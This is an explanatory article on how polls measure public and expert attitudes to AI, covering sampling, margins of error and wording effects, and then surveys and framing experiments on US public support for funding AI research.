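# Public opinion on AI research funding, and how public and expert attitudes to AI risk are measured

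## How people answer survey questions about AI

Public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) measures what people know about the technology, how they feel about it and what they want governments and companies to do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Governments, research funders and campaigners cite such results especially in arguments about how much public money should go into AI research and about the dangers of AI. These dangers range from job losses to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Much of the evidence comes from polls of the general public, though people also cite surveys of AI researchers, audience votes at debates, and workshops where citizens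 question experts.

Polls about AI can seem to contradict each other. In September 2026, two American organisations each published a survey of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research institute, reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern. Both can be right, since a person may expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel good about it overall. To tell whether two polls really disagree, readers need to know whom the pollsters asked and how respondents understood the question.

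### Choosing the respondents

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University gets one by calling randomly generated telephone numbers. Pew and Gallup recruit standing panels at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses, as Roser explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, and the pollster adjusts their answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population.

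Opt-in polls, whose respondents volunteer, can be badly wrong. Roser mentions one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's probability panel. The gap is usually smaller. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, reaching 29,937 adults in all. Its 2023 report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared the answers with 28 benchmarks and found an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

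Pew runs one of those probability panels, so it has an interest in the answer. Enns and Marshall (2026) also have an interest, since they work for a survey firm that uses both methods. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, they argue that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by the label "probability-based". The argument has some merit, because a random invitation does not produce a random sample if most people ignore it, and if those who reply differ from those who don't, the result suffers from non-response bias. But that is a reason to check each survey's record, as Pew does in its comparison.

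Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting the responses. Suppose graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. The pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.7 and everyone else a weight of 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 30% of the others support some policy, the raw result is 45% and the weighted result is 40.5%. This works for characteristics that the pollster knows and adjusts for, such as age or education. It does much less to correct for a panel whose members like computers more than other people of the same age and education do, which is a problem for surveys about AI.

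Weighting can't correct answers from people who don't read the questions. In its polls on the use of AI services, the research group Epoch AI (2026) lists a made-up service among the real ones, and the polling company Ipsos removes anyone who selects it.

### The margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a sample's result is likely to stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

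1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If half of 1,000 respondents say that AI worries them, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. This gives a range from about 47% to 53%. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

Published margins of error are close to what this formula gives. Ipsos (2026) reports 2.2 points for a survey of 2,021 Americans, which matches the formula. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports 1.8 points for 3,488 respondents, where the formula gives 1.7. Weighting typically accounts for a difference like that, because it makes a sample a little less precise than an unweighted sample of the same size.

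The formula for a poll's margin of error accounts only for chance. It doesn't account for people who never answer the phone or for a question that half the respondents misread, so a poll with a margin of 2 points can be 10 points away from what its readers think it measured.

### Wording, framing and order

A pollster who suspects that a phrase affects people's answers can run a split-sample experiment, giving randomly assigned groups different versions of a question and comparing the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. But splitting the sample makes the results less precise. With about 500 people in each of two groups, their answers have to differ by more than roughly 6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

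A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is worded. Pollsters worry about even very small changes in wording. Epoch AI, for example, warned readers that a switch from "past week" to "past 7 days" might affect its results. Often, though, the wording makes no detectable difference. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through the firm YouGov. They asked one group whether AI requires careful management, another whether robots do, and a third whether AI and robots do. More than eight in ten agreed in every group, and the differences between groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may have been a weak test of wording effects, since almost any powerful machine requires careful management.

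A framing effect occurs when the considerations a pollster presents, such as benefits or dangers, influence people's answers. In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed everyone a definition of AI and five applications before asking whether they supported developing it, and 41% were in favour and 22% against. They drew the five from a list of fourteen that included diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam, but no weapons. Since nobody saw a more alarming list, we can't tell from the survey how much the examples affected the answers. Later experiments have varied the description of AI.

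Order effects occur when an earlier question affects the answer to a later one. Pew Research Center's *Question order* distinguishes contrast effects, in which the order makes answers differ more, from assimilation effects, in which it makes them more similar. Early in Zhang and Dafoe's questionnaire, 573 of the 2,000 respondents judged the likelihood of "harmful consequences" of AI, so they had already thought about harm when they reached the question about support.

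The order of the answer options can also affect responses. In 21 surveys with "select all that apply" lists, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 points, and one effect of 15 points. Pollsters shuffle the options so that any advantage of coming first or last is spread evenly.

### Four steps to an answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, uses it to form a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available answers. Errors can occur at each step, and the final percentage doesn't show where they occurred.

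Cognitive interviewing is a method in which researchers ask a small number of people how they arrived at their answers to survey questions. Gallup did this before adding AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe how local interviewers questioned 48 people in the United Kingdom, South Africa, India and Colombia in November and December 2025, including both users and nonusers of AI. Interviews with 48 people are enough to reveal that a question doesn't work, though the sample is far too small to estimate percentages.

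When interviewers asked what AI meant, participants mostly talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the prediction systems that businesses use. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. To create a common understanding, Gallup tried an abstract definition, which said that AI enables devices "to do things that usually require human thinking". This confused people more than it helped. The final definition lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names particular AI tools, with examples that vary by country.

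Since Gallup dropped its abstract definition of AI, respondents have had a clearer idea of what they are judging, but they are mostly judging chatbots and image generators. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, uses an abstract definition close to Gallup's old one in its introduction and adds self-driving cars, medical data and automated manufacturing as examples. Someone who took both surveys could therefore give different opinions of "AI" without having changed their mind.

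People can't recall information about AI if they have never heard of it. In its new questionnaire, Gallup therefore first asks whether people have heard of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't. The interviews also exposed a flaw in the question about how often people use AI. Its top category, "daily", combined people who open a chatbot once a day with people who do so constantly. The two groups felt quite differently about AI, so Gallup split the category.

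Gallup drafted a question that asked, "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?" People had a lot to say in reply, and much of it didn't fit either word. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant felt no personal worry but did worry about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. A South African proudly described ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, and was also afraid that it might kill us. Others distinguished between AI as it is today and AI as it might become. These people had formed judgments, sometimes detailed ones, but the response options would not have captured most of the detail.

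Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. Someone who is 70% hopeful can now say yes to both a good feeling and a bad one. This surely reflects their views better, but it changes what the headline results mean. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's first release. Because the questions were separate, this doesn't mean that most people in those countries feel more positive than negative overall.

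Yes/no questions are also prone to acquiescence, a long-known problem in survey research. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes it as a tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of the question. If acquiescence inflates reports of good and bad feelings equally, the individual percentages are too high, but the balance between them stays the same.

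### What the public counts as AI

Gallup's participants thought of chatbots because they knew chatbots, but Americans in 2018 had to think of something else. In a split-sample experiment, Zhang and Dafoe assigned each respondent one of four terms: AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Without defining the term, they asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. The percentages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, rounded to whole numbers.

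| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Virtual assistants | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 | 36 |
| Drones without a human controller | 53 | 65 | 49 | 58 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
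| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |

People classified machines that talk or move by themselves as AI more often than software that works in the background, even though far more people used Google Search than owned a social robot. This fits a later finding in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), where the most common definition of AI among American participants was "a human-like computer capable of learning".

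Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low numbers. Some respondents may not have been paying attention, since even under "robotics" a third did not tick industrial robots. Others may not have known that these products use AI. Respondents may also have stopped calling something AI once it became commonplace, a habit known as the "AI effect".

Inattention accounted for some of the unticked items. The regression in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* implies that somebody who rushed through the survey in 6 minutes ticked about two fewer items than somebody who took the median 13 minutes. But haste can't explain the differences between the four groups, because random assignment spread hasty respondents across all of them. Google Search was ticked by 52% of those asked about automation and 36% of those asked about AI, a gap well beyond chance with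 some 500 people in each group. A search engine didn't match many people's idea of AI. The experiment can't distinguish people who never knew that Google Search uses AI from people who have stopped thinking of it as AI (the "AI effect"), because both leave the box empty.

Polls from different years are hard to compare because a question can keep the same wording while the technology people picture changes, for example from smart speakers to ChatGPT. People may also picture AI that does not exist yet. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that people who worry about decisions by AI are imagining an autonomous general intelligence, when the policy under discussion concerns the statistical models now in use.

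### Why Ipsos and Pew got different answers

Two polls from 2025 show the combined effect of these differences. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Among Americans, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed, according to Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. Pew Research Center asked how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. In its June 2025 results, 50% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited.

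The Ipsos and Pew questions differ in almost every respect. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which calls to mind things people choose and use, while Pew asked about "increased use", a trend that may arrive whether people like it or not. Ipsos asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and Pew asked how they felt. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something is different from how they feel about it. The Ipsos statement is also favourable to AI, so any tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would make the result more positive.

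The middle option in Pew's question could also help explain the difference between the two results. In Pew's survey, 10% of respondents were mainly excited and 38% chose the middle option. Suppose Pew's respondents had also answered the Ipsos question, and all of the mainly excited group and 32 of the 38 points in the middle group had agreed that the benefits were greater. The total would have been 42%, the Ipsos figure, with the rest divided into 41% who disagreed and 17% who gave neither answer. Nobody knows whether people would have split this way, but both results could describe the same population on the same day.

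In October 2025 the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that benefits outweighed drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about.

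That conclusion is too strong, because nobody assigned the respondents to think about themselves or about society. People who already dislike AI may cite society's problems when an interviewer asks them to explain their view. The overall result is also odd, since 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, whereas Ipsos had found a near tie.

A stronger test is to ask everyone both questions. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one, while 23% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 31% a negative one. People were more pessimistic about society than about themselves, as Second Raven's interviews would suggest, but the difference was much smaller, and negative answers outnumbered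 positive ones on both questions.

Ipsos itself gets numbers more like Pew's when its question is more like Pew's. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which includes a "mixed" answer, 35% of Americans call AI's impact on society today negative and 10% call it positive, while a majority choose the middle answer. Roser collected five recent American surveys, all with probability samples but each with its own wording, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The size of the gap depends heavily on the answer options. Pew's question of June 2026 produced 52% negative and 9% positive, while a Quinnipiac question about whether AI would do more harm or more good produced 55% for harm and 34% for good. It is reasonable to conclude that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but it would be a mistake to quote the 9% or the 34% as the share who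 support it.

All these surveys record opinion as it stands, including the opinions of people who have barely thought about the subject. Those opinions are still worth recording, since people can vote without being informed, and Lau and Nugroho found that many people who had never used AI still gave thoughtful answers about it. A deliberative exercise, such as a deliberative poll, aims instead to measure informed opinion, meaning what people would conclude if they had the time and the facts. The organisers give participants balanced material and experts to question, let them discuss the subject, and only then ask for their conclusions. Because participants have learned things that most of the population does not know, their conclusions are a poor guide to what the next ordinary survey will find.

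## Should government pay for AI research? The Wisconsin survey of 2025

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed 2,519 American adults online between 7 and 16 October 2025 about AI research and who should pay for it (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Most supported the research, but fewer than half supported federal funding for it.

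The researchers described AI to respondents as the ability of machines to "perform certain tasks that normally require human intelligence". They added that such machines can learn and change, which lets some work without supervision and replace humans for many tasks. Their examples were self-driving cars, photo applications that recognise faces, and applications that recommend music and films. They also mentioned medical research, the military and law enforcement, so the description included uses that people might like or fear. The researchers didn't mention chatbots, even when they separately described generative AI before a different set of questions.

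The three statements about research all began "Overall, I support", and respondents rated them on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table combines the three levels of agreement into one percentage and the three levels of disagreement into another.

| "Overall, I support…" | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| research that involves AI | 61.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
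| industry funding for it | 52.1 | 23.7 | 24.2 |
| federal funding for it | 46.5 | 21.3 | 32.2 |

Few people felt strongly about federal funding. The most common answer was "somewhat agree", at 23.9%, while 6.8% strongly agreed and 10.8% strongly disagreed.

### Approving of research and paying for it

At least 14.7% of respondents must have supported AI research but not federal funding for it, about a quarter of those who supported the research. The true share could be higher, because some people may have supported the funding but not the research, and Eom and colleagues did not publish a table showing how the two answers overlapped.

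Support was 9 points lower for industry funding of AI research than for the research itself, even though industry funding costs taxpayers nothing, so reluctance to pay does not seem to fully explain the lower support for funding. Federal funding made more of a difference to opposition, which was about 5 points higher for industry funding than for the research, and another 8 points higher for federal funding.

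The survey doesn't show why they objected. They may dislike federal spending in general, think rich technology companies can pay for their own research, or distrust the administration that would hand out the money. The statement also didn't specify an amount. The federal government already funds AI research, so someone who wanted to halve the budget could truthfully agree with the statement. And the researchers didn't mention taxes or other uses for the money.

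It is also unclear what respondents thought the money was for. "Research that involves artificial intelligence" covers both a hospital using AI to look for tumours and a laboratory trying to build a more powerful model. Of the respondents, 48.6% expected AI to be mostly or very risky for society, and 25.5% expected it to be mostly or very beneficial. At least one respondent in ten must have both supported AI research and considered AI mostly or very risky. Some may have been thinking of medicine, and others of research to make AI less dangerous.

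Whatever Wisconsin respondents had in mind by AI research, they were less willing to fund it than US adults were to fund science in general. According to NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, 88% of adults agreed in 2022 that research which "advances the frontiers of knowledge" is necessary and deserves federal support. In Wisconsin, only 59% favoured federal funding for AI research, even with neutral answers excluded. Part of the difference is surely due to wording, because it's hard to disagree with a statement as flattering as the one NCSES used.

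Americans are also divided over how much public opinion should influence science policy. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI survey with two others from the same panel, on gene editing and lab-grown brain tissue, covering 7,066 people in total. Asked to choose between two statements, 49% said that public opinion should play an important role in policy decisions about scientific issues, and 51% said that it shouldn't, because the issues are too complex for the average person.

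### Who supports public funding

The next table gives the percentage of each group that supported federal and industry funding for AI research.

| Group | Federal | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| Independents | 39.2 | 47.1 |
| Republicans | 44.6 | 52.7 |
| High school or less | 35.2 | 39.3 |
| Some college | 45.6 | 51.3 |
| Four-year degree or more | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| Ages 18–25 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
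| Ages 26–35 | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| Ages 36–64 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| Ages 65 and over | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| Men | 53.7 | 60.0 |
| Women | 40.0 | 45.1 |

There is no column for support for the research itself because the published report contains an error. Its tables headed "research", which break the answers down by party, age, gender, education and income, contain the federal-funding figures instead. They show a total of 46.5% instead of 61.2%. The correct total is in the main table, but the report has no correct breakdowns of support for research.

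The report's opening summary is also unreliable. It gives 54.5% as graduates' support for research and 68.7% as their support for federal funding. Eom and colleagues probably swapped the two figures, since the funding table has 54.5%. The summary's funding figures for men don't match the tables either.

Democrats and Republicans barely differed on the survey's questions about risk, so Eom and colleagues are right to call AI a relatively nonpartisan issue in that respect. The description fits public funding less well. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to support federal funding, but only 4 points more likely to support industry funding. Support for industry funding exceeded support for federal funding by about 8 points among Republicans and independents, and by 2 points among Democrats. This looks like the usual partisan disagreement in the US about federal spending.

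Support for federal funding varied more by education than by party, and graduates were 19 points more supportive than people who had not gone beyond high school. Support also rose with income, from 41.4% in households below $35,000 a year to 58.8% in those with $200,000 or more. Men were 14 points more supportive than women, a gap far larger than chance would produce with about 1,200 people in each group. Among those aged 18 to 25, equal shares supported and opposed federal funding.

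The widest gap in support for federal funding was between people with different attitudes to science. The researchers grouped people by how far they trusted science to produce knowledge, deferred to scientists on public decisions and believed that science benefits society. Support was 32.0% in the lowest group and 62.2% in the highest. A person's answer about AI funding may depend quite heavily on what they think of scientists.

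### An earlier survey, from 2020

Eom and colleagues compare their results with what they call their 2022 report. That date is misleading because YouGov interviewed the report's 2,700 respondents in February and March 2020, well before ChatGPT was released. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020) first published the results in May 2020, in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, and updated the report in April 2022.

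In that earlier survey, 53.3% agreed with the statement "Overall, I support research on AI", 17.1% disagreed and 29.7% were neutral. In 2025, support was 8 points higher, opposition was 2 points higher and the neutral share was 10 points lower. People may have formed opinions about AI between the two surveys, with more of those opinions favourable than unfavourable.

The researchers also changed the survey company, the definition and the question between the two surveys. In 2020 they gave a short definition with no examples, and in 2025 a longer one that mentioned medical research. The question's wording changed from "research on AI" to "research that involves artificial intelligence", which includes work by any scientist who uses AI as a tool. That change in wording alone could account for a rise of several points. The 2020 survey had no question about funding, so the two surveys can't show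 whether support for public funding has grown or shrunk.

### Where the respondents came from

Eom and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but they don't explain how the market research company Bovitz recruited members of its panel, Forthright, or whether the answers were weighted. In Forthright's *Building Together*, Bovitz advertises that it pays members well but doesn't explain how people join.

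Other studies that used the company give more detail about its respondents. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes its Bovitz sample as "nonprobability, opt-in", with quotas for age, gender, education, party and other characteristics. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) puts the Forthright pool at about 300,000 people. The Wisconsin sample was therefore almost certainly opt-in too. In Pew Research Center's comparison, opt-in samples missed the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 points. With an error of that size, true support for federal funding could be a narrow majority or closer to 40%.

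Only 22% of people in the combined sample of Mackey and colleagues had no education beyond high school, compared with nearly four in ten American adults. This could have biased the estimate of support for federal funding. If we apply the sample's mix of education levels to the support in each group, we get 46.6%, almost exactly the published figure, which suggests that nobody weighted the answers by education. With a more realistic mix (38% high school or less, 27% some college, 35% graduates), support would be 44.8%, or 1.8 percentage points lower.

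Careless respondents are harder to deal with. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) found that 7% of 11,114 opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, the share on probability panels was 1% to 2%. Forthright's members, who are comparatively well paid, may differ from Mercer's respondents. But in the study of social media creators, which drew most of its sample from Forthright, 12% of participants failed at least one of two attention checks.

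A habit of agreeing would inflate support for all three Wisconsin statements. If 7% of respondents agreed with everything out of habit, excluding them would lower support from 61% to 58% for research and from 46.5% to 42% for federal funding. The gap between the two would hardly change, because the same people would have inflated both figures. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than either percentage.

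### More money, or less?

Governments usually have to decide whether to spend more or less on AI research than they do now, rather than whether to fund it at all. Two polls from 2025 come closer to measuring public opinion on that decision.

YouGov's *Government Spending* (2025) asked 2,259 American citizens in late February whether the federal government should increase or decrease spending in various areas. Each respondent saw a random 20 of 40 areas. For "artificial intelligence", 28% wanted an increase, 25% wanted to keep spending the same and 35% wanted a decrease. AI and foreign aid were the only two of the 40 areas where more people wanted a decrease than an increase. For scientific research, 54% wanted an increase and 11% wanted a decrease.

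Respondents could ask for more spending on every item, and many did so for nearly all of them, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The list also included veterans' services and care for the elderly, which made AI look like a luxury. YouGov had just asked how wastefully the federal government uses its resources, which may have made people more inclined to favor cuts. The item also referred to AI rather than AI research, so some respondents may have thought of government offices buying chatbots.

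A second poll, on federal investment in "AI and quantum computing", has produced a chart that is easy to misread. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports that Ipsos surveyed 1,022 adults through a probability panel in June 2025 for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. Asked about federal investment in advanced technologies like these two, 19% wanted to increase it, 22% to maintain it and 17% to decrease it, while 41% said they didn't know enough to say.

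Some of that 41% may have had firm views on AI but declined to answer because the question also covered quantum computing. In the same survey, 64% were at least somewhat familiar with AI, but only 21% with quantum computing. Ipsos also offered "I don't know enough to say" as an answer, an option the Wisconsin researchers did not include for their three statements.

Excluding people who were unsure, about a third in each poll wanted an increase. This is some evidence that the two pollsters were measuring the same thing, though the unsure people might not split like the rest. The results are also compatible with the Wisconsin survey. In the YouGov poll, 53% wanted AI spending to rise or stay the same, and most of them could presumably have agreed that they supported federal funding. But it would be wrong to cite the 46.5% in Wisconsin as demand for a bigger budget.

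### A question about China

A fourth poll had a very different result. *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, published by the opinion site Issues & Insights, reported that 54% of Americans wanted the government to invest more in AI. For their February poll, the site and its polling partner TIPP surveyed 1,478 adults online from 29 to 31 January 2025, the same week that news of a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent stock markets down around the world.

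TIPP first asked how concerned people were about China potentially surpassing the United States in AI, and 60% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked whether the government should "invest more in artificial intelligence to stay competitive with China". The options were significantly more (26%), moderately more (28%), "current investments are sufficient" (18%) and the government staying out of AI development (12%), with no option for a modest budget cut.

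| Poll in 2025 | Question | More or in favour | Same or neutral | Less or against | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues & Insights, January | Invest more in AI to compete with China? | 54 | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| YouGov, February | More or less federal spending on AI? | 28 | 25 | 35 | 11 |
| Smeltz and El Baz, June | More or less federal investment in technologies like AI and quantum computing? | 19 | 22 | 17 | 41 |
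| Eom and colleagues, October | Support federal funding for AI research? | 46.5 | 21.3 | 32.2 | – |

Two polls with online samples, taken within four weeks of each other, found 54% and 28% in favour of more money for AI. It's very unlikely that half of the supporters changed their minds in February. The questions differed so much that nobody can say how much of the gap came from mentioning China, how much from the missing "less" option and how much from the DeepSeek news. Isolating the effect of mentioning China would take a split-sample experiment. A 2020 experiment included a funding question, but the researchers varied how they described AI.

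Some evidence suggests that China mattered. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but 53% did when Gallup asked them to consider that other nations might develop them first. Weapons are a special case, because an enemy's weapons are a direct reason to want your own.

Party differences also suggest that asking about competition with China raises support. In the TIPP poll, which asked about it, 61% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats wanted more investment. In Wisconsin, Democrats were more supportive of federal funding than Republicans. Democratic support was about the same in both surveys, but Republican support was 16 points higher in the TIPP poll. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very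 important that the United States lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. But Republicans in the TIPP survey may have been following Donald Trump, who had announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, shortly before the poll.

Polls about American leadership in AI don't measure support for government funding, because people can want their country to lead and still think that private companies should pay for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important, so the two results are closer than the headlines suggest.

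When a question gives people a reason for caution, most don't put beating China first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) describes a similar preference for rules, even if America might lose its lead. TIPP mentioned the danger of doing too little but no danger or cost of doing more. Its 54% is best read as support for investment among people who have just been thinking about China and haven't been given a price.

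### Research to make AI safer

None of the four funding questions separated research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable. This is a serious gap for funders, because someone frightened of AI might want a lot of public money for safety research and none for building stronger models, but would have had to give a single answer covering both.

Support for safety rules doesn't show that people want government to pay for safety research. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, people preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. But companies would bear much of the cost of those standards, while taxpayers would pay for publicly funded research.

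All four funding polls are also American, and their answers depend on American arguments about the federal government and China, so the polls are weak evidence of what people elsewhere would want. In Britain, research funders have asked members of the public about spending priorities in workshops, where people have time to ask what the money is for.

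## How describing AI as progress or danger changes support

A split-sample experiment can isolate the effect of a single phrase, which a comparison of the American polls on AI funding cannot do. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people favour AI more after reading that it brings progress, and less after reading that it is dangerous. One of its questions was about public funding for AI research.

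### One sentence of praise or warning

The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,936 American adults from its probability panel, AmeriSpeak, for the experiment between 17 and 27 March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think much as humans do. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third group read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Bingaman and colleagues call these the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" frames. The fourth group read both, in random order.

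The researchers also randomly assigned people to see no image, an Amazon smart speaker with the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or menacing machines from films, including the Terminator. The four texts and four image conditions made 16 combinations.

Respondents then said how strongly they supported or opposed developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. Each answer scored from 0 for strong opposition to 4 for strong support, with the scores reversed for the ban. The average of the three scores forms an index, with higher numbers meaning more favourable views of AI. Someone who somewhat supports development (3), is neutral on funding (2) and somewhat opposes a ban (3 after reversal) gets 2.67.

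| Text | People | Mean on the index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 | 0.91 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | 0.86 |
| Neither | 469 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Danger | 490 | 2.41 | 0.93 |

On average, all four groups were about halfway between neutral and somewhat supportive. The only reliable difference was the gap of 0.18 between the progress and danger groups. Bingaman and colleagues compared six pairs of groups, and they used a stricter threshold than for a single comparison because more comparisons make a chance difference more likely. With groups of this size, a gap has to be roughly 0.15 to meet that threshold. The progress and danger groups each differed from the group given no text by only 0.09.

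A single text may still have an effect. If the true difference is 0.09, researchers would need more than 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The mean for the group that read both sentences lies between the means of the two groups that read only one, as it would if the messages partly cancelled out, but these differences are also too small to confirm that with a sample of this size.

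Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Bingaman and colleagues report a *d* of 0.17 between people who read about AI as progress and those who read about it as danger, although their printed means and standard deviations give about 0.20. Both values are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about progress would be more favourable about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference.

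The published overall mean is 2.65, which is higher than the mean of every group, so the figures contain either a mistake or an unexplained calculation. The differences between the groups are therefore more reliable than the overall level of support.

The images had no reliable effect alone, but they mattered in combination with the texts. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress text with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the danger text with the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI needed a matching text to interpret the pictures. The gap of 0.48 is more than twice the gap for the texts alone, but it compares the highest and lowest of 16 fairly small groups, and chance tends to exaggerate such extremes.

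Bingaman and colleagues published the effect on the index but not on each question, so the effect on support for public funding alone is unknown. If the texts changed only the answers about funding, a gap of 0.18 on the index would mean a gap of 0.54 on that question, or about half a step on the five-point scale. If they changed only the answers about a ban, the gap on funding would be zero. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that talk of progress raises support for research funding.

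### Longer texts and larger effects

The journal *Science Communication* published the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, and in 2025 it published another by different researchers, who suspected that one sentence was too little to change many minds. In May 2024 they surveyed about 3,000 Americans from Forthright, the panel that the Wisconsin researchers also used. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version promised more accurate diagnoses, better public safety and personal tutoring, while the other warned of errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write.

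People who read the favourable article supported developing AI 0.24 points more than the control group on a seven-point scale, and those who read the unfavourable article supported it 0.67 points less. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the favourable article didn't reduce it.

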